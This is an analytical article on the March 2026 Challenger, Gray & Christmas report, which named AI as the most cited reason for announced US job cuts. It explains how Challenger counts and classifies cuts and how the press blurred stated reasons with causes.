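# The March 2026 Challenger report: AI as the most cited reason for US job cuts

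## What Challenger reported in April 2026

The Challenger report is a monthly count of the job cuts that US employers have announced. Challenger, Gray & Christmas publishes it. The company is a Chicago outplacement firm, which employers pay to help the workers they dismiss find new jobs. On 2 April 2026 the firm published its March count, in which artificial intelligence was the most cited reason for job cuts.

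US employers announced 60,620 job cuts in March 2026, up 25% from 48,307 in February, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Layoffs Rise 25% to 60,620 in March* (2026). The total was 78% lower than in March 2025, when mass federal layoffs swelled the count. Challenger assigns each cut a reason, such as Closing or Restructuring. Artificial Intelligence was the most cited reason in March, with 15,341 cuts, or 25% of the total, followed by Closing with 13,931. Since 2023, when the firm began using the AI label, it has attributed 99,470 cuts to AI, about 3.5% of all cuts announced in that time.

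Challenger, Gray & Christmas published two versions of the cumulative figure. The web version of its *Challenger Report* (2026) gives 99,470, while the press release gives 107,094. Only the web figure matches the firm's other counts. Its *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) put the total at 71,825 at the end of 2025, and the first quarter of 2026 added 27,645, which makes 99,470. The press release figure is higher by 7,624, exactly the number of AI-attributed cuts in January, so the firm probably counted January twice there.

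### Why an outplacement firm counts job cuts

James E. Challenger, the founder of Challenger, Gray & Christmas, was a lawyer whose employer fired him in 1961 for taking time off, according to the firm's obituary, *James E. Challenger, Founder of Outplacement* (2019). He found another law job, but the experience left him interested in how people look for work and what companies owe the people they let go. By the firm's account, he founded the country's first outplacement company in 1966. The firm now sells career coaching and job-search tools, some of which run on AI.

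For a business like that, layoff announcements are sales leads, and the firm tracked them privately for years. The public count began in January 1993, when Sears had just announced 50,000 layoffs, IBM was about to announce the first in its history, and reporters wanted figures for their stories. "But there wasn't any data, so they called us," John Challenger, the founder's son and the firm's chief executive, recalled in Fox Business' *Challenger Thrives in Challenging Economy*.

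The count still works as advertising, and the web version of the March report ends with an invitation to buy outplacement services. That is no reason to think the numbers are wrong, though the report is surely easier to get into the news when AI leads the list of reasons than when closings do.

Many people besides journalists rely on the Challenger report. CME Group (2026), which runs futures exchanges, summarizes each edition for investors and advises them to treat it with caution. In Congress, the Office of Rep. Foushee (2025) cites the October 2025 count in a report on AI and jobs.

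Economists at the Kansas City Fed, one of the US central bank's regional banks, include announced cuts in an index of labor market conditions. They regard the series as a leading indicator, which tends to move before the rest of the labor market. In November 2025, with government data delayed, they used a version of the index with nine inputs. Announced cuts had jumped from 54,064 in September to 153,074 in October, while the other eight inputs had changed little. From these inputs, they estimated that the country had lost an average of 13,000 jobs a month from August to October. If October's cuts had matched September's, the estimate would have been a gain of 47,000 a month. They warned that announced cuts are volatile and that such swings often reverse within a month or two.

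### Announced cuts, layoffs, headcount and unemployment

An announced job cut is a position that an employer has said it will eliminate. Challenger counts it when the news comes out, whether or not anyone has left yet. News stories usually call these cuts "layoffs", as does the headline of Challenger's press release, but the number of people who lose their jobs can be much smaller.

If a hypothetical company announced in March that it would eliminate 1,000 positions by the end of the year and gave AI as the reason, Challenger would add 1,000 cuts to its March total and attribute them to AI.

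Of those 1,000 positions, 150 are vacant. Another 250 go through attrition, as people quit or retire and the company does not replace them. Larkfield plans to dismiss the remaining 600 people, but business picks up in the autumn and it dismisses only 500. Over the same months it hires 200 others for new products. It ends the year with 9,450 employees, 550 fewer than in March.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the official survey counts people as unemployed if they have no job, are available for work and, in most cases, have actively looked for work in the past four weeks. Suppose that by December 320 of the 500 have found new jobs, 70 have retired or gone back to school, and 110 are still looking. Suppose also that 40 of Larkfield's 200 new hires were unemployed when it hired them, and that everyone who left by choice either retired or moved to another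 job. The company's hiring and job cuts would then have raised the number of unemployed people by a net 70 over the year.

| Measure | Larkfield's figure | When it shows up |
|---|---|---|
| Announced job cuts | 1,000 | March |
| Workers covered by WARN notices | 120 | March |
| Layoffs that took place | 500 | May to December |
| Fall in headcount | 550 | Over the year |
| Net rise in unemployment | 70 | By December |

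These numbers are hypothetical, but gaps like these are common. CME Group (2026), summarizing the following month's report, notes that announced cuts may include jobs that are unfilled or only planned, may take weeks or months to happen, and sometimes never happen.

The table's second row comes from a federal law, the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act. A WARN notice is the written warning that the act requires before a large layoff or closure. According to the Department of Labor's *Plant Closings and Layoffs*, employers with 100 or more workers must give at least 60 days' notice, but government bodies that provide public services are exempt. The Congressional Research Service's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act* gives the thresholds. A closing requires notice if at least 50 employees lose their jobs. A mass layoff requires notice if it affects at least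 50 people and a third of the site's workforce, or 500 people at one site whatever their share.

The act applies to job losses at each site separately, not to a company's total. If Larkfield closes a support office with 120 employees in May, it must send notices in March. If it makes its other 380 dismissals at ten offices, 38 at each, the federal act requires no notice for any of them, though some state laws might.

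The official count of layoffs comes from the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS). Every month the Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys a sample of about 21,000 workplaces and estimates how many people left their jobs across the country, according to its *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Technical Note*. JOLTS layoffs, or "layoffs and discharges", are departures that the employer forced and that took place that month. For Larkfield, they would include nobody in March and 500 people between May and December.

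JOLTS layoffs also include many departures that no company would announce. Under the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Data Definitions*, layoffs include people fired for misconduct or poor work and seasonal workers whose season has ended. JOLTS counts quits separately and puts retirements under "other separations". Challenger said in its press release that some of its cuts are workers who will take early retirement offers, but JOLTS would record those people as retirements. JOLTS also sorts departures only by type, so it has no figure for AI to compare with Challenger's.

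### What Andy Challenger said about AI

In the press release, Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, interpreted the March figure mainly as a shift in spending: "Companies are shifting budgets toward AI investments at the expense of jobs." He said AI was actually replacing roles at technology companies, because it can take over coding. Other industries, he said, are still testing the technology, which cannot yet replace whole jobs there but is already causing job losses.

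These claims describe different events. A company that dismisses 500 people to help pay for data centers has not shown that AI can do their work, because it needs the money whether or not the AI turns out to be any good. If it dismisses 500 programmers because software now writes the code, AI is doing work that those people did. Challenger would list both under the same reason, and it does not say how many of the 15,341 cuts were of each kind.

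The claim that AI has replaced jobs outright is also the narrowest, covering only coding jobs in the technology sector. The press release does not estimate how many of these jobs AI has replaced or name an employer where this happened. Among the technology companies it mentions, Dell accounts for most of the sector's March total, Oracle had not released a figure, and Meta was cutting staff in its Reality Labs division as it turned towards AI. A month later, when AI was again the most cited reason for job cuts, Andy Challenger put more emphasis on budgets. CME Group quoted him as saying that the money for these roles was going to AI, whether or not AI was taking over the jobs.

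He was more guarded about banks and other financial institutions, which he said were feeling the effects of AI but were also cutting costs in traditional ways at an uncertain time. He advised workers to get used to prompting AI systems, saying that many employers now set goals for AI use and are rewriting job descriptions around what the technology can do. He expects people to spend more of their time directing AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, and to need good judgment to do it.

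### How the press presented the figure

Challenger scheduled the release for 7:30 a.m. Eastern time, and Bloomberg's story, published by Bloomberg Law as *US Job-Cut Announcements in Tech Keep Rising With AI Adoption* (2026), is timestamped the same minute. The full text, which ran the next day as The Star's *US job-cut announcements in tech keep rising with AI adoption* (2026), reported that AI "accounted for" a quarter of layoff announcements. The phrase can mean either that AI was the stated reason for a quarter of the cuts or that it caused them. Bloomberg also included context that many other reports left out. Actual layoff rates were still low, and the payroll company ADP had estimated a gain of 62,000 private-sector jobs in March.

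About twenty minutes later, Yahoo Finance published a story headlined *Layoff plans ticked up last month, with employers citing AI*, which mahatmakanejeeves (2026) reposted on a discussion forum. The headline closely matches what Challenger measures, which is employers' layoff plans and the reasons they cite for them.

Other outlets were less precise. CFO Dive (2026), a news site for finance executives, opened by calling AI the "leading cause" of layoff announcements, then two sentences later wrote of layoffs "attributed to AI". The headline of Allwork.Space's *AI Was Responsible for 25% of All Layoffs in March* (2026) presents announcements as layoffs and a stated reason as a cause. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *AI Causes Mass Layoffs in Technology, Transportation Markets* (2026) is even less accurate, because Challenger's release does not connect AI with the cuts in transportation.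 The release instead mentions pressure from the war in Iran on that sector, which announced only 539 cuts in March.

Challenger's own wording encourages some of the confusion between the causes of job cuts and the reasons employers cite. In its December report, the firm wrote that AI had been "responsible for" 54,836 announced cuts in 2025, then in the next sentence that AI had been "cited" in 71,825 since 2023, as if the two words meant the same. In CBS News' coverage of the April count, *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs*, the headline calls AI a cause, while the first sentence calls it the leading reason companies cite. One of the clearest explanations of the difference appeared in *AI Leads All Reasons For U.S. Job Cuts In March, Report Says* (2026), from Search Engine Journal, a trade publication for web marketers. It said that employers had stated these reasons, that nobody had independently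 verified them as causes, and that companies may cite AI when the cuts are part of a broader cost restructuring.

Readers can check whether employers cited AI for job cuts by reading the companies' announcements. Checking whether AI caused the cuts, meaning that these employers would have kept the positions without it, would take evidence about each company's sales, costs and earlier hiring, and about what its AI systems now do. Challenger's monthly report does not contain that evidence.

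A company's stated reason for job cuts may differ from the actual one, so the AI total could be too high or too low. A company with weak sales might attribute cuts it would have made anyway to AI, since investors sometimes reward companies for talking about AI. CBS News mentions the sneaker maker Allbirds, whose shares rose about 600% after it announced a pivot to AI. A company whose software has taken over a department's work might instead call the change a restructuring, which would leave its cuts out of the AI total. Challenger filed 8,726 of the March cuts under Restructuring, and its published table doesn't show whether AI lay behind any of them.

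## How announced job cuts are counted

Before Challenger's staff can assign a reason to a job cut, they have to learn of it, decide how many jobs to count, and classify it by month, industry and state. The firm has published very little about how they do this. Its monthly reports include a few one-line notes under the tables and an occasional example in the text, but they don't list sources or the employers behind the total, so outsiders have to infer most of the rules from the numbers.

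### Where the cuts come from

CME Group describes Challenger's count as based on "mass layoff data from state departments of labor", which presumably means WARN notices, but these can't account for the full count. Krolikowski and Lunsford (2022) collected these notices from state employment offices for *Advance Layoff Notices and Aggregate Job Loss*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland study. From 2014 to 2019, the notices covered about 270,000 workers a year. The states in the sample account for almost 85% of new claims for unemployment benefits, so the national figure might be around 320,000. Challenger counted an average of 526,000 cuts a year over the same period. Even if its total included every WARN notice, roughly 40% of the cuts must have come from other sources.

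Some of the firm's other sources appear in its reports. For example, it took Dell's cuts from the company's annual filing. The smallest case it has described is at Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx that eliminated 12 nursing posts. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report July 2026* (2026) cites a press release from the nurses' union and an article in the news site Gothamist. Twelve posts is far below the 50 that would normally trigger a WARN notice. The state table in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *March 2026 Challenger Report* (2026) lists as few as 9 cuts in Wyoming and 10 in Maine, so there is no sign of a minimum size.

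The monthly totals come from only a few hundred announcements, so one large employer can change the total or the ranking of industries and reasons. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report October 2025* (2025) reports nearly 450 job cut plans that month, just under 400 in September and roughly 350 in March 2025. The average plan covered about 340 positions in October and almost 800 in March, when the federal government was making mass layoffs.

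Challenger does not explain in these reports which news outlets or databases its staff search, or whether they check WARN notices in every state. It also does not explain how they handle a company that has reportedly begun layoffs but has not released a total, as with Oracle in March, or how they tell whether a WARN notice is part of a cut they have already counted.

### Choosing a month, a number and a place

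A recent example shows how much depends on these choices. In November 2026 Procter & Gamble said it would cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply jobs, including contractors, by 2030, according to Morningstar's *P&G to Cut Up to 30% of Product-Supply Workers Amid Automation Push* (2026). The company had earlier put the workforce in these areas at 52,000 people in 35 countries, according to trend.at's *Procter & Gamble will bis 2030 durch Jobabbau 10 Mrd. sparen* (2026). On that basis, the plan would cut 10,400 to 15,600 positions worldwide over about four years.

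Challenger, Gray & Christmas seems to have counted all of Procter & Gamble's announced job cuts in its November total. The firm reported 16,807 cuts in consumer products that month, the sector's highest total since at least 2012, and Procter & Gamble was the only company it named in that sector. Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, led all states with 15,790 cuts, up from 1,380 a year earlier.

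According to a note in the July report, Challenger "records the announced figure" when employers announce a range or a reduction over several years. But a range has two figures, and Challenger doesn't say in the note which one it uses. Ohio averaged only about 1,200 cuts a month from January to July, so the top of the range seems more likely in this case. The two ends differ by 5,200 cuts, about 7% of November's national total.

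Challenger can also count cuts late. When it counts cuts reported in an annual filing, which covers a year that has already ended, some of the workers may have left months earlier. The monthly total therefore includes both jobs that are already gone and jobs that may last until 2030.

Challenger says it assigns job cuts to the site of the layoff or the corporate headquarters, whichever the announcement gives, so a national reduction can be counted in a single state. UPS, which delivers nationwide but has its headquarters in Atlanta, announced 30,000 cuts in January 2026, according to Trading Economics' *October US Job Cuts Reach 22-Year High*. Georgia's total for the first quarter was 33,935, up from 564 a year before. The effect is even clearer in the federal layoffs of early 2025. Challenger listed 279,445 government cuts nationwide that quarter and 278,711 cuts of all kinds in the District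 of Columbia, although most federal employees work elsewhere.

The firm sorts cuts into 30 industries, apparently by employer and not by the work people did. If so, a recruiter laid off from a software company counts as a technology cut, just like a programmer. Some employers could fit several industries. For example, press reports put Amazon's October 2025 cuts at 30,000, but they cannot be under Retail, which had only 2,431 cuts that month. Technology cuts rose from 5,639 to 33,281.

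### Cuts that are not US layoffs

The number of announced job cuts can differ from the number of people who lose jobs because, as CME Group cautions, posts may be vacant, cuts may take a long time to carry out, and plans may be cancelled. In its summary of the October 2025 count, CME Group adds that a cut can also be the withdrawal of an earlier plan to hire, for a job nobody ever held. Challenger's notes mention neither vacancies nor withdrawn hiring plans, so there is no way to tell how common they are.

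Besides early retirements, the notes mention workers who take "other special considerations" to leave. The firm has a reason category for voluntary severance and buyouts, with 361 cuts in March 2026. That figure probably understates total voluntary departures, because the firm could classify buyouts offered during a reorganization under Restructuring.

Challenger does not seem to go back and subtract announced cuts that never happened. Its totals for January, February and March 2026 were the same in the July report as in the March one. It does correct some arithmetic errors. The March press release overstated the cumulative AI total, but by July the total was 184,538, which agrees with the firm's other figures. In its report for October 2025, Challenger wrote that employers had announced 2,304,755 cuts through October 2020, but its own table gives that number for the whole of 2020. CME Group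 gives 2,162,904 for the first ten months.

Counting worldwide reductions probably distorts the total more. The financial blogger Wolf Richter, in *Low-Fire Low-Hire Job Market, after Massive Overhiring by Big Tech & Others*, objects that Challenger counts cuts to companies' global workforces. He cites Amazon's 30,000 cuts, for which the company had not disclosed the US share. Challenger's usual phrase, "U.S.-based employers", is accurate, but a hurried reader will take it to mean US jobs. The Ohio figure for November 2026 supports Richter's point, because counting only Procter & Gamble's American jobs is unlikely to have produced it unless nearly all the affected positions are in the United States.

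Amazon's cuts may also have been counted twice. Trading Economics lists another 16,000 cuts at the company in January 2026. If these were part of the 30,000 from October, and Challenger entered all 30,000 that month, the series includes 16,000 positions twice. Washington, Amazon's home state, had 40,108 cuts in October and about 20,700 in January and February combined, so both rounds seem to be in the data. Without a list of employers, it is impossible to tell whether they overlap.

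### What the count misses

Most job losses never make the news. A restaurant that lets four people go will not issue a press release, and a large company can dismiss people a few at a time without announcing it. CME Group warns that Challenger's count leaves out such gradual cuts. Hiring freezes can also shrink a workforce, but Challenger counts them only if the employer announces how many positions it will cut.

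According to the Cleveland Fed study, private employers laid off or discharged about 17 million people a year from 2014 to 2018. Challenger counted an average of 513,000 announced cuts a year over the same period, or about 3% of that total, even if every announced cut was a private-sector layoff in the United States. WARN notices covered about 1.5%.

The gap between Challenger's count and actual job losses may be growing. Fortune (2025) reports an analysis by the jobs site Glassdoor that found layoffs of fewer than 50 people rose from well under half of the total in the mid-2010s to more than half by 2025, at least in some data. If companies have moved from one big announcement to several small ones, Challenger could record fewer cuts while just as many people lose their jobs.

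These omissions do not cancel out the vacant posts and foreign jobs in any predictable way. Statistical Ideas (2014), a statistics blog whose author had called the firm about its methods, pointed out that Challenger gives no estimate of sampling error and does not correct for how representative its cases are. The direction of the error is just as unclear for AI-attributed cuts. Large technology companies get heavy press coverage, which would push their share up, but a small firm that stops replacing its copywriters without announcing it will not appear.

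### The series since 1989

Challenger's table of quarterly totals begins in 1989, four years before the firm's public count. The total rose from 9,850 in the first quarter of 1989 to 67,250 in the fourth, but this increase may have as much to do with how many announcements people were collecting as with the economy.

The 1992 total is exactly 500,000 and has an asterisk that Challenger doesn't explain. The first two quarters add up to 196,301, which leaves 303,699 for the last two. Those are listed as 151,849 and 151,850, so someone evidently took a round number for the year and split the remainder in half.

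From 1993 on, the numbers look like a real count, but they show more announced cuts in 2001 (1,956,876) than in 2009 (1,288,030), although the later recession was much worse. By contrast, the national index that Krolikowski and Lunsford built from WARN notices peaked higher in 2008–09 than in 2001. Challenger's series may be more sensitive to large companies with well-publicized troubles, of which there were many when the dot-com boom ended.

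The series is not seasonally adjusted either, and its seasonal pattern has changed. Fourth-quarter cuts averaged 74,733 a month between 2003 and 2013 but 42,927 in the decade after. Andy Challenger attributes the drop to social media making layoffs before the holidays look cruel. A standard seasonal adjustment would take some time to reflect such a change.

### Do the announcements predict layoffs?

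Even with these flaws, the count could still be useful if it rises before layoffs do. The most direct test of this is in *Layoff Announcements* (2026), a post on the economics blog Econbrowser. The post seasonally adjusts Challenger's quarterly totals, leaves out the pandemic and compares the totals with JOLTS layoffs using a Granger causality test. This test checks whether past values of one series help predict another, beyond what the second series' own past predicts. It does not establish causes, despite its name.

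The author could reject, at the 1% level, the hypothesis that announced job cuts have no predictive value for layoffs, and expected layoffs to rise going into 2026. The post doesn't give the size of the effect, so it is hard to know how many more layoffs to expect from an extra 10,000 announced cuts. The test also used quarterly totals of all cuts, so it offers little support for drawing strong conclusions from a single month or a single reason category.

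Statistical Ideas had reached the opposite conclusion in 2014, finding no useful early warning in the series. It based this on looking at charts of Challenger's numbers, smoothed with a four-quarter moving average. This smoothing can delay turning points, so the charts were not a very fair test of whether the series moves early.

Recent evidence on whether announced cuts lead to higher unemployment is also mixed. New claims for unemployment benefits stayed low after announced cuts jumped to 153,074 in October 2025. Richter put the four-week average of claims at 214,750 just after Thanksgiving, within the range of the previous four years. Some of the October cuts had not happened by then, and some were abroad. The American Staffing Association's *The week of April 22, 2026* (2026) still found that layoff announcements were not fully translating into higher unemployment.

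Krolikowski and Lunsford gathered almost 75,000 WARN notices and used monthly data from 28 states to test whether the notices predict changes in the labor market. They controlled for each state's recent benefit claims, unemployment and employment. When notices covered 1,000 more workers in a month, new benefit claims rose by about 270 the next month, an effect they call small. Private employment growth slowed by about 2,100 jobs over two months, which is large next to the average monthly change of 2,600. Nationally, their WARN series had a correlation of 0.81 with JOLTS layoffs at workplaces with 50 or more employees and 0.38 with layoffs at smaller ones.

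Adding the notices to a forecasting model also reduced errors by 3% to 5% when predicting the unemployment rate three to twelve months ahead, according to slides by Krolikowski and Lunsford (2021), *Advance Layoff Notices*.

These results are for WARN notices and don't necessarily apply to Challenger's total. A WARN notice lists a US workplace, an expected date and a number of workers, and an employer that gives too little warning can owe those workers back pay. The Cleveland Fed researchers also removed revised notices to avoid counting the same workers twice. Challenger may well use many of the same notices, but it also counts corporate targets like Procter & Gamble's, which have none of these safeguards.

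## How a cut comes to be classed as AI

After Challenger's staff count an announcement, they assign its cuts to a reason. Their choice depends on what the employer said and how they interpret it.

### The reason categories

Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *July 2026 Challenger Report* (2026) lists 25 reasons for job cuts. Some, such as Tariffs, Avian Flu and Market/Economic Conditions, are outside pressures. Others, such as Closing, Restructuring and Cost-Cutting, describe what the company is doing but not why. If an insurer shuts a call center because a chatbot now answers most of the questions, the job cuts could accurately be classed as Closing, Restructuring, Cost-Cutting or AI.

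The list of reasons changes with the news. DOGE Actions, which covered federal cuts by the Department of Government Efficiency, was the largest category in 2025 but had dropped out of the table by July 2026. Artificial Intelligence first appeared in the report for May 2023. Bloomberg Law's *Job Cuts From AI Are Just Beginning, Challenger Report Suggests* (2023) noted the new category, which accounted for 3,900 cuts, or about 5% of the month's total. A day later, *The A.I. job culling has already begun* (Shin, 2023) said in Fortune that 3,900 people had lost their jobs "due to the technology", so the confusion between a cited reason and a cause dates from the category's first appearance.

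The 2026 table has two other labels for technology. "Technological Update (automation)" had 1,353 cuts from January to July. Challenger uses "Technological Update (possibly AI)" when a company gives new technology as the main reason for its layoffs and alludes to AI without tying it directly to the cuts. The July report gives no such definition for "Artificial Intelligence", but presumably a company has to tie AI directly to its cuts for them to get that label.

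### When an employer gives several reasons

Challenger counts each cut under only one reason. Its 25 figures by reason for January to July 2026 add up to exactly 477,033, the total number of cuts, and its 28 figures for 2025 add up to that year's total of 1,206,374. If Challenger counted a cut under every reason the employer gave, the sums would be higher than the totals.

Challenger's wording suggests that it usually counts all the cuts in an announcement under the main reason, though it could split them, with 600 under AI and 400 under Closing, for example. In its April 2026 report, the firm wrote that AI was the primary reason for the year's cuts at chemical companies, though foreign competition was "also at play". It doesn't explain how it chooses the primary reason when a company gives two without ranking them.

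How a cut is classed matters most when the ranking is close. AI led Closing by 1,410 cuts in March 2026, so moving one announcement of 1,500 jobs out of the AI category would have put Closing first, and Dell's announcement was larger than that.

### Visa and Montefiore

Challenger used two cases in its July 2026 report to show how ambiguous the AI label can be. It considered Visa the straightforward one. On July 28, Visa said it would cut about 2,600 jobs, or 7% of its workforce, mainly in technology and product teams. Challenger classed the cuts as AI because Visa had attributed them to an efficiency push in which AI would reshape work.

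Visa's own statements were less direct. Reuters' *Visa to lay off 7% of staff as efficiency push deepens* (2026) quotes a staff memo in which chief executive Ryan McInerney wrote of "driving efficiency across the company" to free up money for its best opportunities. According to Fox Business' *Visa slashes thousands of jobs in efficiency push*, he also wrote that Visa had to keep changing how it operates and that AI was playing a key role in that shift. CNBC's *Visa Is Cutting 7% of Employees in Efficiency Push* cites a person with direct knowledge of the decision who called AI a significant factor but not the only one. Challenger's description of the case closely matches CNBC's full headline, which ends "as AI Reshapes Work", so Challenger's staff may have relied on the news coverage.

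NUS BizBeat's *The Visa story is not about layoffs but about two revolutions* notes that the cuts came in the same week that Visa reported its strongest quarter on record, with net revenue up 14%. Weak sales are therefore an unlikely explanation, but the results don't show that AI can do the work of 2,600 people.

Mastercard, Visa's closest competitor, had announced similar cuts six months earlier. Reuters' *Mastercard to lay off 4% of its global workforce, CFO says* (2026) reports that Mastercard attributed the cuts to a strategic review and expected a restructuring charge of about $200 million. Challenger's reports don't show how it classified them, but Restructuring seems the obvious category. If so, cuts at two companies in the same business, with access to the same technology, were classified differently largely because one company mentioned AI.

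If Challenger had filed Visa's 2,600 cuts under Restructuring too, AI would still have been the leading reason for job cuts in July, but its lead over Market/Economic Conditions would have shrunk from 3,010 cuts to 410.

The harder case was Montefiore, the Bronx hospital system, which eliminated the posts of 12 utilization review nurses. These nurses read patients' charts and argue for insurers to cover the care doctors have ordered. Their union, the New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA), says Montefiore is replacing them with AI software from the company Datavant. In NYSNA's *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026), Marilyn Shuler, who had worked at Montefiore for 39 years, asked the hospital to stop the layoffs and keep a licensed nurse on the final review. The union worries that without a nurse's judgment, complicated cases will be overlooked and patients will miss treatment.

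Joe Solmonese, a senior vice president at Montefiore, called the union's claims "inaccurate and misleading" in an email to The Real News Network, and Montefiore representatives denied that Datavant had replaced workers. A spokesperson described the company's tools as a nonclinical program that helps with paperwork, but did not say whether it uses AI.

Montefiore's nurses had ratified a new three-year contract in February, after a strike that began on January 12, according to Fortune (2026). The union says the layoffs violate that contract and has filed a class-action grievance. By Challenger's account, the contract would require the hospital to meet with union leaders if it were replacing people with AI, so attributing the layoffs to AI has consequences for Montefiore that it did not have for Visa.

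Challenger noted that Datavant advertises AI tools on its website, but it filed the 12 cuts under Technological Update (possibly AI) because the hospital had not made clear which product it was using. An incident monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, also covers the case, but its entry, *New York Hospital Replaces Nurses with AI* (2026), says in an AI-generated explanation that the event "clearly involves an AI system replacing human nurses". The OECD warns that such entries do not represent its official views, and this one states the union's main claim as fact.

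Challenger's label is the more cautious one, but it doesn't really fit the firm's own definition, which requires the employer to give new technology as the main reason for the layoffs. At Montefiore, the union gave that reason and the hospital denied it.

If the union is right, Montefiore is a clearer example of AI replacing workers than Visa is, because the software took over a specific task from 12 people. Yet only Visa's cuts count towards the AI total. Challenger has classed only one health care announcement as AI, for 39 cuts at a California telehealth provider in October 2025. AI may well have eliminated few health care jobs so far, but because the classification depends on the employer's account, the count would be low even if AI had eliminated many.

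### The two labels in 2025

Twelve cuts are too few to affect a national total, but the boundary between the two categories mattered a great deal in 2025. Challenger, Gray & Christmas classed 54,836 cuts that year under Artificial Intelligence and 20,219 under Technological Update (possibly AI). The combined total of 75,055 is 37% higher than the figure for Artificial Intelligence alone. Earlier in the year, most of the cuts that might have involved AI were classed under Technological Update.

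| Total for 2025 through | Artificial Intelligence | Technological Update (possibly AI) |
|---|---|---|
| May | 0 | 20,000 |
| June | 75 | 20,000 |
| July | 10,375 | 20,219 |
| September | 17,375 | 20,219 |
| October | 48,414 | 20,219 |
| December | 54,836 | 20,219 |

The May figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report May 2025* (2025). Subtracting the later months gives the AI totals for September and October. The firm's *October Challenger Report* (2025) gives 31,039 AI-attributed cuts for October, and the firm reported 6,280 for November.

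Challenger's descriptions of the two labels have been confusing. The text of *Challenger Report June 2025* (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, 2025) explicitly attributes 75 of the 20,000 technological cuts to AI, but its table lists the 75 separately. A month later, *Summer Lull Ends* (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, 2025) described the AI cuts as "another 10,375", which also counts them separately. *Stunning new data reveals 140% layoff spike in July* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported the figures for both labels in Fortune, which later corrected the headline and text because they had mixed up the annual and monthly numbers. Only 219 of the 20,219 technological cuts were new in July.

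Challenger, Gray & Christmas almost certainly moved the other 20,000 cuts from Restructuring to Technological Update (possibly AI) after it published its April 2025 figures. Its *April 2025 Job Cuts Plunge* (2025) lists 67,627 Restructuring cuts for January to April. The May report lists 62,015 through May, including 14,388 in May itself, which leaves 47,627 for the first four months, exactly 20,000 fewer. The May report also lists exactly 20,000 cuts under Technological Update, none of them from May. The figures for five other reasons, including Closing and Tariffs, match exactly across the two reports.

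A number that round suggests a single employer, and UPS is a good candidate. It announced 20,000 cuts at the end of April 2025, and Challenger's tables imply about 24,700 cuts that month in Georgia, where UPS is based, after only 564 in the whole first quarter. But Challenger doesn't name the employer, and the technology sector's 27,021 cuts in April could include a cut of that size by another company.

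UPS gave several reasons for its cuts. Chicago Star's *UPS to cut 20,000 jobs, close 73 sites* mentions greater use of technology and a plan to handle fewer packages for Amazon. KRDO, a Colorado broadcaster, reported that UPS would partly or fully automate 400 facilities, with machines to sort and label packages and to load and unload trucks. UPS's chief executive, Carol Tomé, said the changes would "lessen our dependency on labor". Challenger could reasonably have classed these cuts under Closing, Contract Loss, Restructuring or automation. If these were the cuts that Challenger moved, the firm put all 20,000 under one reason and later switched them to another, and nearly all of the "possibly AI" total for 2025 came from that decision.

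The Technological Update total was still 20,219 in December, so Challenger had not moved these cuts to AI, and they don't explain the rise in AI cuts in the second half of the year. Challenger added 44,461 cuts to the AI category after July, 31,039 of them in October. If it filed Amazon's 30,000 cuts that month under AI, that one classification accounts for more than half of the year's AI total.

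A change in how Challenger labels new announcements is harder to rule out. From August 2025 to June 2026, it filed 146,204 cuts under AI and none under Technological Update (possibly AI). At least one employer in those eleven months probably blamed new technology while only hinting at AI. Perhaps Challenger's staff had become more willing to file such cases under AI, or had stopped using the vaguer label until the Montefiore case.

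Employers' wording has changed too. Andy Challenger said in the July 2026 report that companies had swung "from hedging to aggressively citing" AI. Consistent with this, cuts with no stated reason fell from 19,772 in the first seven months of 2025 to 1,837 in the same months of 2026, a much steeper drop than in cuts overall. Either employers are giving reasons more often or Challenger is finding them more often.

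Some of the increase in AI-attributed cuts is probably real, since the technology improved a great deal over this period and companies spent heavily on it. But Challenger counted no AI-attributed cuts in the first five months of 2025 and 112,713 in the first seven months of 2026. AI's effect on jobs is unlikely to have grown that much in about a year, so changes in wording, coding or both must account for part of the difference.

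### Errors in both directions

Martha Gimbel, who directs the Budget Lab at Yale University, doubts that AI caused as many cuts as employers say. HRD's *US firms accused of ‘AI‑washing’ job cuts* reports her comments to The Guardian about the 2025 figures, which attributed more than 54,000 cuts to AI and fewer than 8,000 to tariffs. She said most economists would find that "implausible", because ChatGPT had been out for only three years and workforces do not adjust to a new technology that quickly.

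Her argument is a good reason to doubt that AI had taken over the work in all those jobs. It applies less to cuts that companies make to pay for AI, because they can make those as soon as they have to start paying. And because it is about how technology spreads in general, we can't use it to tell which announcements are wrong.

Challenger files all the cuts in an announcement under one reason, which can inflate the AI total even when the employer is honest. If AI was behind half of Visa's cuts, Challenger's July figure for AI includes 1,300 cuts that had other causes. The practice can also make the total too low, because when AI is a company's second reason, none of its cuts count toward the AI total.

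Employers may also leave AI out of their explanations. In July 2025 Andy Challenger told CFO Dive that he suspected this was happening, HR Dive reported. He said some companies "don't want press on it" and were using terms such as "technological update" instead. His firm's figures give that example little support, since almost all the cuts in the Technological Update category were first listed under Restructuring. He could still be right, because companies can use plenty of other vague terms.

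Some announcements mention AI but leave its role unclear. Recruit Holdings, which owns the jobs sites Indeed and Glassdoor, linked its July 2025 layoffs to building a better experience for job seekers and employers "using AI", according to HR Dive. That could mean that AI had taken over the laid-off workers' tasks, that the company wanted different staff to build AI products, or that it wanted to spend the money from the cut salaries on computing.

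Challenger listed 176,808 cuts under Restructuring, Closing and Cost-Cutting from January to July 2026, and 112,713 under AI. If AI was the main reason for a tenth of the cuts in those three categories, the AI total is about 17,700 too low. If AI was incidental to a fifth of the cuts listed under AI, the total is about 22,500 too high. Both shares are hypothetical, and the real ones can't be calculated from Challenger's tables.

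If the errors stayed about the same size, the monthly figures could still show whether AI-attributed cuts were rising or falling, but Andy Challenger expects the errors to change. He thinks that as governments begin to regulate AI, companies will word their announcements more carefully, making AI's effect on jobs harder to track. A future fall in the AI total might then mean only that employers had stopped mentioning AI.

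## Dell's annual filing and the make-up of the March figure

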